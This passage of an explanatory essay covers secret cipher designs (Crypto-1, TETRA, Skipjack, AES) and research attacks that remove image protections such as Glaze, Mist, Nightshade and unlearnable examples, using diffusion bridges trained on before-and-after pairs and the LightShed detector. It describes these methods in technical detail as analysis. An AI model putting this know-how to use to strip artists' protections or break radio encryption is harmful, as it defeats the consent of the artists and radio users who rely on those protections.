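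Operators could not replace the cards nearly as fast. Seven years later, the MIFARE Classic was still the world's most widely deployed contactless smart card, according to Meijer and Verdult's *Ciphertext-only Cryptanalysis on Hardened Mifare Classic Cards* (2015).

Size and price, as well as secrecy, help explain why the cipher was weak. Crypto-1 took up about 400 units of circuit area, while the smallest known version of AES, the standard public cipher, needed 3,400. Cards with stronger ciphers cost at least twice as much. But some of the flaws didn't save any space. Restarting the random number generator at every use required extra circuitry, and Nohl and colleagues estimated that a better generator and a 64-bit cipher would have fitted into the same area. If the design had been public, outside reviewers would probably have noticed this before NXP sold a billion chips.

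### TETRA: secret algorithms in a police radio

The European standards institute ETSI developed the TETRA standard in the 1990s. Police forces, armies, railways and electricity companies around the world use it. ETSI published most of the standard but disclosed the encryption algorithms only to approved parties who signed a confidentiality agreement, and it required manufacturers to protect them against reverse engineering. Of the four ciphers, TEA1 and the little-used TEA4 were for general use, TEA2 was for European emergency services, and TEA3 was for emergency services elsewhere.

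Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023), in *All cops are broadcasting*, extracted the first three from an ordinary Motorola radio. A flaw in the radio's command interface let them run their own code on it, but the algorithms were inside a module encrypted with AES-128, which only a protected part of the processor could open. They got the key by timing the decryption, without breaking AES itself. They removed part of a lookup table from the processor's fast memory, fed in many made-up modules, and measured how long each took to decrypt. The delays depended on the key, so with enough measurements they could work it out.

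TETRA's algorithms therefore became public through a device. Others may have obtained them much earlier through a leak, which the radios' users would have had no way of knowing about. Meijer and Bokslag's slides for *All Cops Are Broadcasting* (2023) suggest that the most capable adversaries probably got the specifications by theft or from manufacturers in their own countries.

TEA1 accepts an 80-bit key but compresses it to 32 bits before using it, which leaves about 4.3 billion possible keys instead of 1.2 × 10²⁴. Critical Comms' *Five TETRA vulnerabilities found, as full findings released* reports that the researchers needed about a minute to find a key on an ordinary laptop. Secrecy did give TEA1 some protection, because someone without the algorithm has no direct way to test even a 32-bit guess. An attacker who had the algorithm needed only recorded traffic to find the key.

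In *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the responsible technical body at ETSI, defended the design to Zetter, saying that export controls had ruled out a stronger key. When asked why nobody had told customers the real strength, he answered that the algorithms were private. Manufacturers knew about the reduction, but a pipeline operator who bought radios with an "80-bit key" usually could not have found out. The secrecy hid the weakness from the people who depended on the cipher, while a foreign intelligence service may well have known about it.

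Another serious flaw affected all the ciphers, and an attacker could exploit it without knowing how any of them worked. A TETRA radio's keystream depends on the key and the time, and the radio takes the time from network broadcasts that it cannot authenticate. An attacker with a false base station can set a radio's clock back to the moment of a message recorded earlier. The radio then encrypts its next transmission with the same keystream, as the Lorenz operator in Vienna did in 1941. If the attacker can guess what the radio is sending now, he can recover the keystream and read the old message.

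Meijer and colleagues point out that anyone could have found this flaw in the public part of the standard. They suspect that the secrecy around TETRA discouraged researchers from looking. Murgatroyd took some comfort from the flaw being in the public part, since it meant that, apart from TEA1, the faults were in the protocol and not in the algorithms. He also said that ETSI knew of no attacks, but agreed with Zetter that an intelligence agency would not report its own attacks.

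The researchers informed the Dutch authorities in December 2021 and published their versions of the algorithms in August 2023. ETSI had meanwhile developed three replacements, TEA5 to TEA7. Murgatroyd told Zetter that these would also be secret because governments had strongly recommended it, and he said obscurity was "also a way of maintaining security". But in November 2023, ETSI announced that it would release all the algorithms for TETRA's radio link, including the new ones.

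Murgatroyd had also recommended that users who needed high security add a second, end-to-end layer of encryption. The Hacker News' *Radio Encryption Flaws* (2025) reports that the same researchers reverse-engineered one such product and presented the results in August 2025. According to The Stack, they disclosed six more vulnerabilities, four of them critical. An attacker without the key could insert voice messages into an encrypted call. Much like TEA1, the product also secretly shortened its key, in this case reducing a 128-bit AES key to 56 bits, so buyers who trusted the public algorithm were also relying on a secret change to it.

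### What the outputs contributed

Of these three systems, only Lorenz's design was worked out from outputs alone. Nohl and colleagues mention a similar case, involving a cipher that Texas Instruments used in car keys. Researchers began with a rough published diagram and filled in the rest by observing the device's responses to known keys and inputs. They then started a Ford with a copied key. Nohl and colleagues argue that this approach works only if the attacker already has some idea of the structure and the cipher has statistical weaknesses. The outputs of a sound cipher are pseudorandom and should reveal nothing useful about its design.

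Most secret ciphers of recent decades became public in other ways. People took software apart to obtain A5/1 and A5/2, which encrypted mobile phone calls, and Hitag2 and KeeLoq, which secured car remote controls. RC4, which Ronald Rivest designed and his company kept as a trade secret, became public in 1994 when somebody anonymously posted its code on the internet. These cases are good evidence that a widely distributed algorithm will not stay secret, but much weaker evidence that an attacker can usually infer an algorithm from its output.

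Attackers could do more with a cipher's output once they knew its design. An attacker who knew Crypto-1's design could find the key from one or two exchanges with a reader, and for TEA1 a short recording was enough. Both ciphers were weak, and secrecy had kept people from exploiting the weakness easily. But knowing the design is of little use against a strong cipher. Meijer and colleagues, for example, had the full designs of TEA2 and TEA3 and found no serious weakness in either.

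### Governments' secret ciphers, and AES

Governments still keep some ciphers classified, and many of these are presumably strong. The US National Security Agency (NSA), for example, has a set of unpublished algorithms for especially sensitive information. The usual explanation of how this fits Kerckhoffs's principle is that the agency designs these ciphers to stay secure even if they are disclosed. Classification is then only an additional obstacle for attackers, and it also prevents other countries from copying the design.

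Skipjack is one of the few NSA ciphers that outsiders have been able to check. In 1993 the US government let five outside experts examine it in secret. They reported that its strength did not depend on keeping the algorithm secret, and that the government had classified it for other reasons, including law enforcement. The NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998. Within months, Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir had published an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds (repetitions of the cipher's basic scrambling step). Nobody has published a practical attack on the full version, so the experts' claim has held up. But the margin of one round is smaller than most cryptographers would like, and the 80-bit key is now too short.

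An agency with hundreds of codebreakers can perhaps do without public review, because its own staff can try to break a cipher before anyone uses it. Most organisations that keep an algorithm secret have no such staff. Even when the reviewers are good, users have to trust them. The same ETSI committee, some of whose members worked for governments, produced both TEA1 and TEA3, and TEA1 was deliberately made far weaker. Outsiders find it hard to tell a secret cipher that experts have made strong from one that they have deliberately weakened.

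The United States avoided this problem when it chose AES. In 1997 its standards agency, NIST, invited cryptographers from any country to submit designs, and in 1998 it published fifteen candidates. The competing teams had good reason to look for faults in one another's designs, and they reported them publicly. NIST named five finalists in 1999 and the next year chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. In 2003 the US government approved AES for classified information, requiring the longer key sizes for top secret material. The best-known published attack on the full 128-bit version still takes about 2¹²⁶ steps, roughly a quarter of the work of trying every key.

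## Learning to reverse an image protection from before-and-after pairs

Anyone can make before-and-after pairs for a public image protection by running the program on some pictures. By contrast, John Tiltman needed a German operator's mistake and about ten days of guesswork to get one long pair from the Lorenz machine. In *BridgePure*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on such image pairs, without examining the protection's code, and used it to clean other protected pictures. Against most of the protections they tried, a few hundred pairs were enough to make the cleaned pictures almost as useful for training as the originals. Against Glaze, they used as few as five pairs.

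### What the attacker starts with

The attacker has a large collection of protected pictures and wants to train a model on them, but does not have the originals. She has black-box access to the protection tool, P, and a small set of unprotected pictures that resemble the originals but include none of them. For a painter, these might be works he posted before he started using protection, or photographs that visitors took in a gallery. For a private person, they might be pictures that other guests took at a party. The attacker runs each unprotected picture x through the tool and keeps the pair (x, P(x)).

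Wang and colleagues call this risk protection leakage. Anyone with an unprotected picture can use the tool to make the protected version, because the tool does not check who owns the picture. The attacker has to get the unprotected pictures elsewhere, so a painter who had protected all his work from the start, and never let anyone photograph it, would be harder to attack. Few people are in that position. The attacker can also save protected pictures and wait for an unprotected one to turn up.

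Wang and colleagues describe only one of the tools they tested, Glaze, as closed-source. Researchers have published the methods behind the others, and the team treated those tools as black boxes to simulate a secret algorithm. They have since warned several providers of protection tools and recommend restricting who can run the tools.

### How a diffusion bridge works

The model they train is a variant of the diffusion models behind most image generators. To train an ordinary diffusion model, developers add more and more random noise to pictures until only noise is left, and a network learns to remove it a little at a time. The network can then start from pure noise and produce a new picture. A mimic has little use for a new picture, because they want the original of one particular protected picture.

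Zhou, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Denoising Diffusion Bridge Models*, replaced the noise at the far end with a second picture. Mathematicians call a random process with both ends fixed a bridge. In this case one end is the original x and the other is its protected version x'. In the form that Wang and colleagues use by default, a picture part of the way across is

xᵣ = (1 − r)·x + r·x' + σ·√(r(1 − r))·z.

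Here z is fresh random noise for every pixel, and σ sets the amount of noise. The formula gives exactly the original x at r = 0 and exactly the protected version x' at r = 1. In between, it gives a blend of the two plus noise, which is strongest halfway. If a pixel has brightness 100 in the original and 104 in the protected version, its value halfway is 102 plus or minus some noise.

Training repeats four steps:

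1. Pick a pair (x, x') and a random r.
2. Compute xᵣ from the formula, with new noise.
3. Give the network xᵣ, x' and r, and have it estimate x.
4. Adjust the network to make the squared error of the estimate smaller.

Strictly, the training compares scores, where the score is the direction in which a small change to xᵣ would make it more probable. The formula relates the score to x, so a network that can estimate one can estimate the other. Wang and colleagues ran 100,000 rounds of training, with 16 to 256 pairs in each.

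To clean a new picture, the attacker starts at the protected end of the bridge, where r = 1 and she has only the protected picture x'. The network estimates the original, and the program moves the picture a short way along the bridge towards that estimate. They repeat this from each new position, for 40 moves in total. A setting called s controls how much randomness the program adds along the way.

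The one-step network described earlier learns to output the average of the plausible originals, which may be blurry. The bridge is meant to sample one of those originals instead.

The network is also conditioned on x', meaning that it receives the protected picture at every step. Because the protection makes only small changes, x' still contains nearly everything in the original, including most of the brushstrokes and textures, and the network can copy these into its output. Purifiers that don't use pairs often add noise to the picture and then remove it, which tends to remove fine detail too. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a purifier of this type blurred a car's lights and wheel hubs, while the bridge kept them sharp.

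They also used two standard similarity scores to measure how close the cleaned CIFAR-10 pictures (small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle) were to the originals. The bridge brought the pictures closer to the originals than the protected versions were, while the other purifiers they tested moved them further away. Consistent with this, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that ordinary purifiers mostly smooth over a perturbation and rarely restore the original. So the bridge seems to reverse the protection and not just damage it.

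To learn the reversal, an attacker needs matched pairs, each showing the same image before and after protection. *Structured Diffusion Bridges* (2026) describes matched pairs as a requirement of the method that Zhou and colleagues introduced. Separate collections of protected and unprotected images would not be enough, so access to the protection tool is valuable because it lets the attacker make the pairs.

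### Why the attacker sometimes adds noise first

A network that trains on very few pairs may memorise them and then do badly on other pictures. To counter this, Wang and colleagues sometimes replace x' with

√(1 − β)·x' + √β·z

before training, and do the same to the pictures they want to clean. With β = 0.02, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.14. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as they usually do in such models, that is about 18 of the 255 grey levels, more than twice the largest change most of these protections could make to a pixel.

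Because the noise is new each time, the network never gets the same input twice, which presumably makes memorising harder. But the noise also hides fine detail that the network could otherwise have copied. In tests with 1,000 pairs, the noise helped the attacker against some of the protections that were hard to reverse, but limited how much the attacker could recover from easier ones.

### Tests on unlearnable examples

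Most of the experiments concerned unlearnable examples, which are training pictures with small changes that make a classifier trained on them perform badly on ordinary pictures. Researchers also call the technique an availability attack, although the "attacker" is the person protecting the data. Many such protections work by giving the classifier a shortcut. One of them, OPS, changes a single pixel. If every training picture of a horse has a bright spot in the same place, a classifier can learn to recognise horses by the spot alone, and then fail on new pictures without it.

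Two other protections are EM and TAP. EM searches for changes that make the training pictures so easy to classify that training does little to make the classifier learn their real content. TAP searches for changes that make an already trained classifier mistake one kind of object for another, so that a new classifier trained on the changed pictures learns the wrong associations.

Wang and colleagues tested 14 protections of this kind. They tried nine on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. Three others were designed to also work against models that learn without labels, and two did not require the pictures' labels. For CIFAR-10, the team set aside 40,000 pictures as the attacker's target and drew the pairs from another 10,000. They protected the target pictures, cleaned them with the bridge, trained a new classifier on the result, and measured its accuracy on 10,000 untouched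 test pictures. For comparison, they trained classifiers on the originals and on the protected pictures. They also ran tests on 100 categories of ImageNet, a large photo collection, and on WebFace-Subset, which contains photographs of 100 people. The table shows selected results, averaged over repeated runs.

| Pictures and protection | Accuracy without protection | With protection | Cleaned, 500 pairs | Cleaned, 4,000 pairs |
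|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, EM | 94.01% | 23.79% | 93.64% | 93.87% |
| CIFAR-10, OPS | 94.01% | 13.67% | 93.31% | 93.50% |
| CIFAR-10, REM | 94.01% | 20.96% | 84.34% | 93.50% |
| CIFAR-10, TAP | 94.01% | 9.51% | 86.81% | 92.91% |
| CIFAR-100, EM | 74.27% | 6.73% | 73.17% | 73.52% |
| CIFAR-100, TAP | 74.27% | 3.59% | 62.75% | 70.96% |
| ImageNet subset, EM | 66.18% | 6.83% | 65.89% | 66.02% |
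| ImageNet subset, TAP | 66.18% | 17.48% | 62.76% | 64.34% |
| WebFace-Subset, EM | 87.84% | 1.72% | 87.80% | 87.60% |
| WebFace-Subset, TAP | 87.84% | 3.24% | 82.48% | 87.46% |

On WebFace-Subset, EM reduced a face classifier's accuracy almost to chance. An attacker with 500 before-and-after pairs restored it to within 0.04 percentage points of its original level. That was one pair for every fifty of the 25,000 protected photographs, or about five pairs per person.

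TAP resisted removal best. On CIFAR-10, it still lowered the classifier's accuracy by about seven points after cleaning with 500 pairs, and by about five with 2,000. A purifier trained on 10,000 unprotected pictures and no pairs reached 91.60%, and the bridge needed 4,000 pairs to overtake it. REM, a version of EM hardened against a common countermeasure, also resisted 500 pairs but not 2,000. Neither protection would do much for its users against a patient attacker, since running a tool 4,000 times takes only computer time, though finding 4,000 suitable unprotected pictures may be harder.

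The attack takes fairly little computation. Training took about a day on one high-end graphics card, though seven and a half hours gave equally good results for WebFace-Subset. Once trained, the bridge cleaned an ImageNet picture in about two seconds, and the attacker can reuse it on any number of similar pictures.

### How much the pairs themselves contribute

An attacker who has unprotected pictures could also train on them directly, and unlearnable examples are known to be vulnerable to this. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) says that in the standard test the defender perturbs the entire training set, although in practice people may protect only part of it. Wang and colleagues found that using unprotected pictures to make pairs worked much better than training on them directly. Mixing 500 of them into the protected CIFAR-10 set gave an average accuracy of 49.3% across the nine protections,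 while making pairs from the same 500 and training a bridge gave 91.9%. Even 4,000 unprotected pictures, used directly, gave only 80.3%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from learning about the protection from the pairs, which the attacker can then apply to all 40,000 pictures.

An attacker needs fewer than 500 pairs if the protection is easy to reverse. With LSP, which adds fairly regular patterns, 100 pairs restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 93%. On CIFAR-100, 100 pairs restored it to only 50%, and 200 pairs to 69%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of pairs per category, since the same total gives CIFAR-100 a tenth as many for each. An attacker interested in only ten or twenty of the hundred categories could manage with five pairs from each. The classifier then recognised those categories better than one trained on unprotected data, probably because the other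 categories were still protected and it had little to confuse them with.

Switching between protection methods did not stop the attack in a simulation by Wang and colleagues, in which a tool picked one of five protections at random for each picture. In Shannon's terms, the choice of method is a key with only five possible values. With 250 pairs, the bridge restored CIFAR-10 accuracy to 93.00%, so a single network could apparently learn to reverse all five methods. The mixture was also a weaker protection to begin with. A classifier trained on the mixed pictures reached 61.60% before any cleaning, whereas each method alone had kept it below 24%.

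### How far the numbers apply outside the laboratory

In some of these tests, the attacker got her pairs in a way that would not always be possible. EM and REM optimise their changes for a whole set of pictures together, so if the attacker ran them on her own small set, she might get different kinds of changes from those in the target pictures. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues protected her pictures and the target pictures together and gave her the pairs. They acknowledge that this may be slightly stronger leakage than their threat model allows. This caveat applies to the EM results in the table, including the one on faces. LSP fits the threat model, and it protected faces no better than EM, with accuracy rising from 2.33% to 87.80% after cleaning with 500 pairs.

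A further test used three variants in which the developer fixes the protection using the target pictures alone and the attacker then applies it to her own pictures. On CIFAR-10 with 500 pairs, cleaning restored accuracy to 93.98% for EM, 92.99% for OPS and 80.20% for TAP. The TAP result is noticeably worse for the attacker than in the main test, but it rose to 93.07% with 4,000 pairs. The EM variant is an easier target than the original because it uses one pattern per category, much like the fixed pattern that an attacker can find by subtraction. The test did not include REM.

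Wang and colleagues tried four combinations of s and β for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and two values of s for the other photo collections, then reported the best results. They present these as the worst damage that leakage can do. A real attacker has no large set of labelled test pictures for choosing the settings, although she could hold back some of her own unprotected pictures. The settings make little difference for EM or LSP but a large difference for TAP, so her results for TAP would probably be somewhat worse.

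She also needs training pictures similar to the ones she wants to restore. When Wang and colleagues trained the bridge on 4,000 pairs from CIFAR-100 and used it on CIFAR-10, it worked well against OPS (93.43% accuracy) and LSP (90.26%), whose patterns are regular. Accuracy was lower against TAP (78.18%) and EM (63.90%), and only 30.22% against REM. When they trained it on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and used it on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred, accuracy stayed below 60% against every protection, compared with 74.27% for unprotected pictures. Both collections contain tiny photographs of everyday things, so even a modest mismatch between training and target pictures can spoil the attack on these protections.

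### Glaze and Mist

For the test on art, Wang and colleagues got permission from Stanislav Voloshin, who publishes his paintings online as @nulevoy. They protected twenty of his paintings with Glaze 2.1, at high intensity and the slowest, most thorough setting, and separately with Mist, another tool against style mimicry. To make the leaked pairs, they ran five or ten of his other paintings through the same tools. They then cleaned the twenty protected paintings, trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the results, and used it to generate ten subjects in his style, such as a piano and a village in a thunderstorm.

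Five pairs provide a lot of training data because the paintings are large. The team cut random 512-by-512-pixel squares out of them to make 1,000 smaller pairs. Five paintings of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels contain about ten million pixels, some twenty times as many as 500 CIFAR pictures. As with the invented rule about neighbouring pixels, the attacker can learn from every part of a picture, so counting pictures understates how much evidence she has.

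When the generator was trained on uncleaned paintings, its imitations were full of irregular patterns if the paintings had gone through Glaze, and regular blocks if they had gone through Mist. Neither appeared after the paintings were cleaned using either five or ten pairs. The bridge also preserved sharp brushstrokes, which matter for copying a painter's style, while the best competing purifier smoothed them out.

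The evidence for this is weaker than for the classifiers, consisting only of example images, in the main text and appendices, for one artist and one generator. Nobody counted how often the attack succeeded, and no panel of artists compared the imitations with ones made from unprotected paintings, as Shan and colleagues had done when they tested Glaze. The images are good evidence that the visible disturbance was gone, but they don't show how often a painter would recognise his own style in the results.

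For the same reason, it is hard to tell how well the attack would work on newer protections. Wang and colleagues knew of none that could withstand purification by diffusion models. *BlurGuard* (2025) has since reported a protection against AI editing that remained effective after each of seven purification methods, partly because it relies little on the fine-grained changes that such methods smooth away. Relying less on fine changes might not help against a bridge, which can learn both coarse and fine changes from pairs, but it would take an experiment to find out.

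The appendices suggest that an attacker may need even less to remove protections from art than the threat model assumes. A bridge trained on ten protected and unprotected paintings by Claude Monet also removed the patterns from Voloshin's work, so the attacker may not need any unprotected pictures by the target artist. She may not need pairs from the same tool either, since a bridge trained on pairs from Mist was effective on paintings protected with Glaze, and one trained on Glaze greatly reduced the patterns from Mist. For classifier protections, however, a bridge trained on one often did little against another. The art results again rest on example images. If they hold more generally, an attacker could defeat a tool kept entirely private by training on a public tool that makes similar changes.

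## Learning to recognise and subtract a protection

In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the attacker already knew which pictures were protected, but a company that collects millions of pictures from the web does not. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise protected pictures and estimate the perturbation, so that an attacker can subtract it. *GLEAN* (2024) had already described a remover trained in the same way, on the output of a public tool, and reported promising results against Glaze 2.1, a version whose developers claimed better resistance to removal methods that add noise.

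### Estimating the change instead of the picture

Foerster and colleagues made training examples by running pictures through the publicly available protection tools. Subtracting each original from its protected version gives the perturbation. Suppose three neighbouring pixels have brightness 100, 100 and 140 in the original, and 102, 98 and 141 in the protected version. Given 102, 98 and 141, the network is trained to output +2, −2 and +1.

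The network is an autoencoder, which has two halves. The encoder compresses its input into a shorter list of numbers, and the decoder expands that list into an image. Developers usually train an autoencoder to reproduce its input. In LightShed, as Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, explain, the encoder learns to suppress what the picture shows and the decoder learns to draw only the perturbation. If δ̂ is the network's estimate of δ, the cleaned picture is

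x_clean = x' − δ̂.

Since x' = x + δ, the cleaned picture differs from the original by δ − δ̂, the error in the estimate. If the network outputs +1, −2 and +1 in the example, the cleaned pixels are 101, 100 and 140.

The network therefore does not have to redraw the picture. Brushstrokes and textures stay unchanged unless the network includes them in its estimate of the perturbation. However, when the perturbation is uncertain, the network tends to underestimate its size. If +2 and −2 seem equally likely at some pixel, the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is 0, and subtracting 0 leaves the protection in place there.

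### How a blank estimate marks an unprotected picture

LightShed decides whether a picture is protected by computing the entropy of the estimate. Entropy, in Shannon's sense, measures how widely a set of values is spread. If a fraction pᵥ of the pixels in δ̂ have the value v, then

H(δ̂) = −Σ pᵥ log₂ pᵥ.

The entropy is 0 if all pixels have the same value, 1 if two values are equally common, and 8 if all 256 grey levels are equally common. LightShed classifies a picture as protected if the entropy is above a threshold, which Martin and colleagues give as about 0.07. An estimate that is blank except for one pixel in a hundred exceeds this threshold.

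(Martin and colleagues also describe protective perturbations as "low-entropy", which sounds like the opposite. They mean low compared with the picture itself. Compared with a blank image, the entropy is high.)

Such a low threshold can work only if the network's output for an unprotected picture is almost blank. A network trained only on protected pictures would not have learned to do this, and might output a plausible Glaze pattern for any picture. The obvious solution is to train on unprotected pictures too. For these, x' = x, so the correct output is zero at every pixel, and the network has to learn when there is nothing to subtract.

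LightShed's network seems to have learned to recognise Nightshade's changes very well. Foerster and colleagues report a true positive rate of 99.98% and a true negative rate of 100%, which means it missed about one Nightshade picture in 5,000 and raised no false alarms. They also report that LightShed works against Glaze and several other tools, and that a single model can recognise the output of different tools.

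### What the network has to learn

Because Glaze and Nightshade compute a new δ for every picture, a network can learn to recognise or subtract the changes only if they have something in common. Martin and colleagues looked for common features in nine pictures in different styles, each in four versions: untouched, treated with Glaze, with Nightshade, and with Nightshade followed by Glaze. They also analysed 42 other pictures, half digital illustrations and half 3D renderings.

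Martin and colleagues' best evidence comes from Fourier analysis, which describes a picture as a sum of waves. Broad waves make up the shading and short ones the fine detail, and their directions depend on the edges in the picture. In a rendering of a hand, Glaze's changes were concentrated in the directions where the picture already had strong waves, whereas random noise would have added waves about equally in all directions. A cube and a drawing of a tent showed the same tendency, for Nightshade as well as Glaze. Martin and colleagues show this with examples and do not measure how closely the directions match. If the pattern holds generally, an attacker can partly predict the changes from the protected picture, because it is similar enough to the original.

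Another test by Martin and colleagues reveals much less about the perturbations. They blacked out one square of the clean picture at a time, measured the average difference from the protected version, and mapped the results. They interpret the map as showing where the perturbation depends on the picture's content, but it mostly shows how bright each square is. Blacking out a medium grey square changes its pixels by about 128 levels, far more than the perturbation does, so faint random noise would produce nearly the same map. They noticed that the maps for all the tools looked almost identical on a smoothly shaded cube, and attributed this to the cube's lack of texture. But the calculation itself causes the problem, so it affects every picture.

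They also examined LightShed's inner layers and found that the encoder's second and third layers responded strongly to protected pictures, while the fourth and fifth hardly responded. A small group of channels (sets of units that each detect one kind of pattern) reacted to protection in picture after picture, regardless of style. This suggests that the tools leave recurring small-scale patterns that LightShed can detect without identifying what the picture shows. The layers still contained plenty of information about content. When Martin and colleagues plotted the network's internal descriptions of the pictures, the four versions of each picture stayed close together. Within each of these clusters, the untouched and Nightshade versions formed separate groups.

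Low entropy alone doesn't make a perturbation easy to remove. The fixed pattern of coin tosses has an entropy of 1, because half its values are +2 and half are −2. A fresh pseudorandom pattern for each picture would have the same entropy, but no feasible learner could predict it. Entropy depends only on how often each value occurs, not on where it occurs, so LightShed's success against these tools is better evidence than any entropy figure that an attacker can predict their changes.

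### Patterns from outside the training set

A network that recognises several tools is useful to an attacker, but recognising a tool it never trained on would be more impressive. Martin and colleagues ran a relevant experiment with LightShed, without retraining it. They took the patterns left by Glaze, by Nightshade and by both together, along with three kinds of random noise. They weakened each pattern with each of six masks at eight strengths, and added each result to a clean picture. This gave 288 test images, 48 for each kind of pattern.

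| Pattern added to the picture | Average entropy of LightShed's estimate | Classified as protected |
|---|---|---|
| Nightshade, then Glaze | 2.460 | 100% |
| Nightshade | 1.271 | 93.8% |
| Fine random noise | 2.418 | 77.1% |
| Glaze | 0.908 | 50.0% |
| Random noise, enlarged twofold | 0.164 | 41.7% |
| Random noise, enlarged fourfold | 0.002 | 0% |

LightShed produced an almost blank estimate for the coarsest noise and never classified images with that noise as protected. Martin and colleagues explain that such noise is unlike anything in LightShed's training data. A new protection with equally unfamiliar patterns might also go undetected, at least until an attacker could run the tool that applies it and train on the output.

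LightShed classified 37 of the 48 images containing fine random noise as protected, although such noise does not protect an image. The true negative rate of 100% may therefore not hold for grainy photographs or scans of textured paper.

The figure for Glaze does not mean that LightShed misses half of all Glaze pictures. Martin and colleagues present it as a result for protected pictures, but they had only nine of those for each tool, and no share of nine comes to 50.0% or 93.8%. Both percentages fit the 48 masked images exactly, as 24 and 45 of them. The masks had weakened the patterns, and at the lowest strength LightShed classified only 30.6% of images as protected, counting all six kinds of pattern. (Elsewhere in the paper, Martin and colleagues write that LightShed detected the Glaze pattern in nearly all cases. The averages in their table agree with one another only if the figure is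 50%.)

The combination of Nightshade and Glaze was the easiest to detect. LightShed found it in all 48 images, and the entropy of its estimate was nearly twice as high as for Nightshade alone. The test used one background picture, so the exact figures may differ for others, but two rounds of changes plausibly leave more to detect than one. Artists who follow the Nightshade developers' advice not to rely on it alone may therefore make their pictures easier to detect.

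### Whether the cleaned pictures are usable for training

The University of Cambridge, where Foerster works, announced that LightShed makes protected pictures usable again for training AI models. A small difference between x_clean and x would not prove this, because Glaze's changes are also small and still mislead a model. The remaining error δ − δ̂ might still move the picture's features, or the subtraction might introduce new flaws. Testing the claim requires training a model on cleaned pictures and looking at what it generates.

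Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, did this for Mist, mainly to compare LightShed with general image models. Murtuza Jadliwala is an author of both this paper and the LightShed paper, and the LightShed team supplied a network already trained for Mist. Pleimling and colleagues divided 100 cat pictures, from a collection that Foerster and colleagues had also used, into groups of five. For each group they used Textual Inversion, which leaves the image generator unchanged but searches for a new "word" that makes it produce the subject of the five pictures. They then generated 50 images with each word.

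Fifteen people compared images in pairs. One image in each pair came from unprotected pictures, and the other from Mist pictures that had either been cleaned with one of several removal methods or left uncleaned. Three people judged each pair. In over 85% of the pairs involving LightShed, the majority preferred the image from unprotected pictures, both for its quality and for how well it showed a cat. Pleimling and colleagues conclude that LightShed "fails to effectively remove the Mist protection".

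Their own data allow another explanation, that part of the damage in the LightShed images came from the subtraction. When the comparison image came from uncleaned Mist pictures, the judges showed no statistically significant preference, so the test did not establish that Mist worked. The study had only 100 pairs for five conditions, or about twenty each, and could easily have missed a moderate effect of Mist. Either way, LightShed's output was not as good as unprotected pictures for this purpose. The result also concerns only Mist and one way of personalising a generator. It does not contradict what Foerster and colleagues report about Nightshade, but it is a reason not to assume that LightShed cleans every protection equally well.

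### What detection adds to removal

Detecting a protection is easier than removing it, because an attacker can detect it by combining weak evidence from the whole picture. Suppose the attacker has a poor copy of the fixed coin-toss pattern that is correct at only 60% of the million pixels. Subtracting it from a protected picture would restore 600,000 pixels and leave the other 400,000 off by 4 levels. The average squared error would rise from 4 to 6.4, so the attacker would do better to leave the picture alone.

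The same poor copy is good enough for detection. The attacker measures each pixel's brightness relative to the average for ordinary pictures. She adds up the values at the pixels where her copy goes up, and subtracts the values where it goes down. In an unprotected picture the pluses and minuses mostly cancel. With a spread of 50 grey levels per pixel, the total is typically within about 50 × √1,000,000 = 50,000 of zero. In a protected picture, the pattern adds

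1,000,000 × 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 400,000,

which is eight times the typical variation. She could hardly fail to notice it. LightShed uses a different test, but it can also draw on the whole estimate, so it may recognise a protection that it removes badly.

An attacker who can detect a protection but not remove it can still discard the protected pictures. A company that trains a generator on scraped images can do this because it may not need any particular picture. This is a serious problem for Nightshade as a poisoning attack. About a hundred poisoned pictures of a subject such as dogs could be enough, but if a detector misses only one in 5,000, people would have to post about 500,000 to get that many into the training set. That is far more dog pictures than such a set typically contains. The detection rate may be lower on the open web, because websites resize and compress pictures and newer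 versions of Nightshade may leave different patterns. If the detector caught 90% of them, about a thousand poisoned pictures would be enough.

An artist still benefits when the company discards their picture, because the company does not train on it, and Nightshade's developers describe it as a deterrent to unauthorised training. But the discarded picture no longer helps artists whose work is unprotected.

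False alarms matter less to a company that only discards the pictures its detector flags. Suppose one picture in 10,000 is protected and the detector wrongly flags one unprotected picture in 1,000. Ten of every eleven flagged pictures will then be unprotected, but the company loses only about 0.1% of its data by discarding them. If it wants to keep every picture, it can run the removal step on just the flagged ones. With LightShed this takes almost no extra computation, because the program has already computed δ̂ to detect the protection.

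Someone who wants to copy a particular painter's style cannot discard many pictures just because Glaze protects them. Detection can still help him find unprotected pictures, since many artists had work online before Glaze existed. If he finds about twenty, he may not need to clean the protected ones. If he finds only five or ten, he can use them to train a bridge, as Wang and colleagues did.

Anyone with Glaze or Nightshade and some pictures can build a detector like this. The LightShed team releases its own code only on request and for research, which may delay people who can't write their own. But the tools needed to make the examples are easy to get, and together they have been downloaded nearly nine million times. A watermark can have a secret key so that only its owner can detect it, but Glaze has no key. Its perturbation has to affect models run by strangers, so a stranger's network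 can learn to respond to it too.

The developers of a protection could include a detector such as LightShed in their search for δ and accept only changes that it fails to detect. This would give them less freedom to choose changes that mislead a generator. An attacker could still download the new version, use it to make new examples and retrain the detector. Pictures already posted with the old version would remain as easy to detect as before.

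## Attacks that learn nothing about the protection

Several simple attacks work against many protections without using the protection tool's output. They rely only on a model of what ordinary pictures look like. Letting fewer people run the tool might therefore stop attacks like BridgePure and LightShed, which train on its output, but it would not stop these simpler ones.

### Adding noise and rebuilding the picture

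The attacker first adds random noise to the protected picture x':

y = x' + σz = x + δ + σz.

Here z is fresh noise for every pixel and σ sets its strength. A generative model then produces a clean picture that could plausibly lie behind y. In an idealised version, the model treats everything added to the original as noise and picks x with probability

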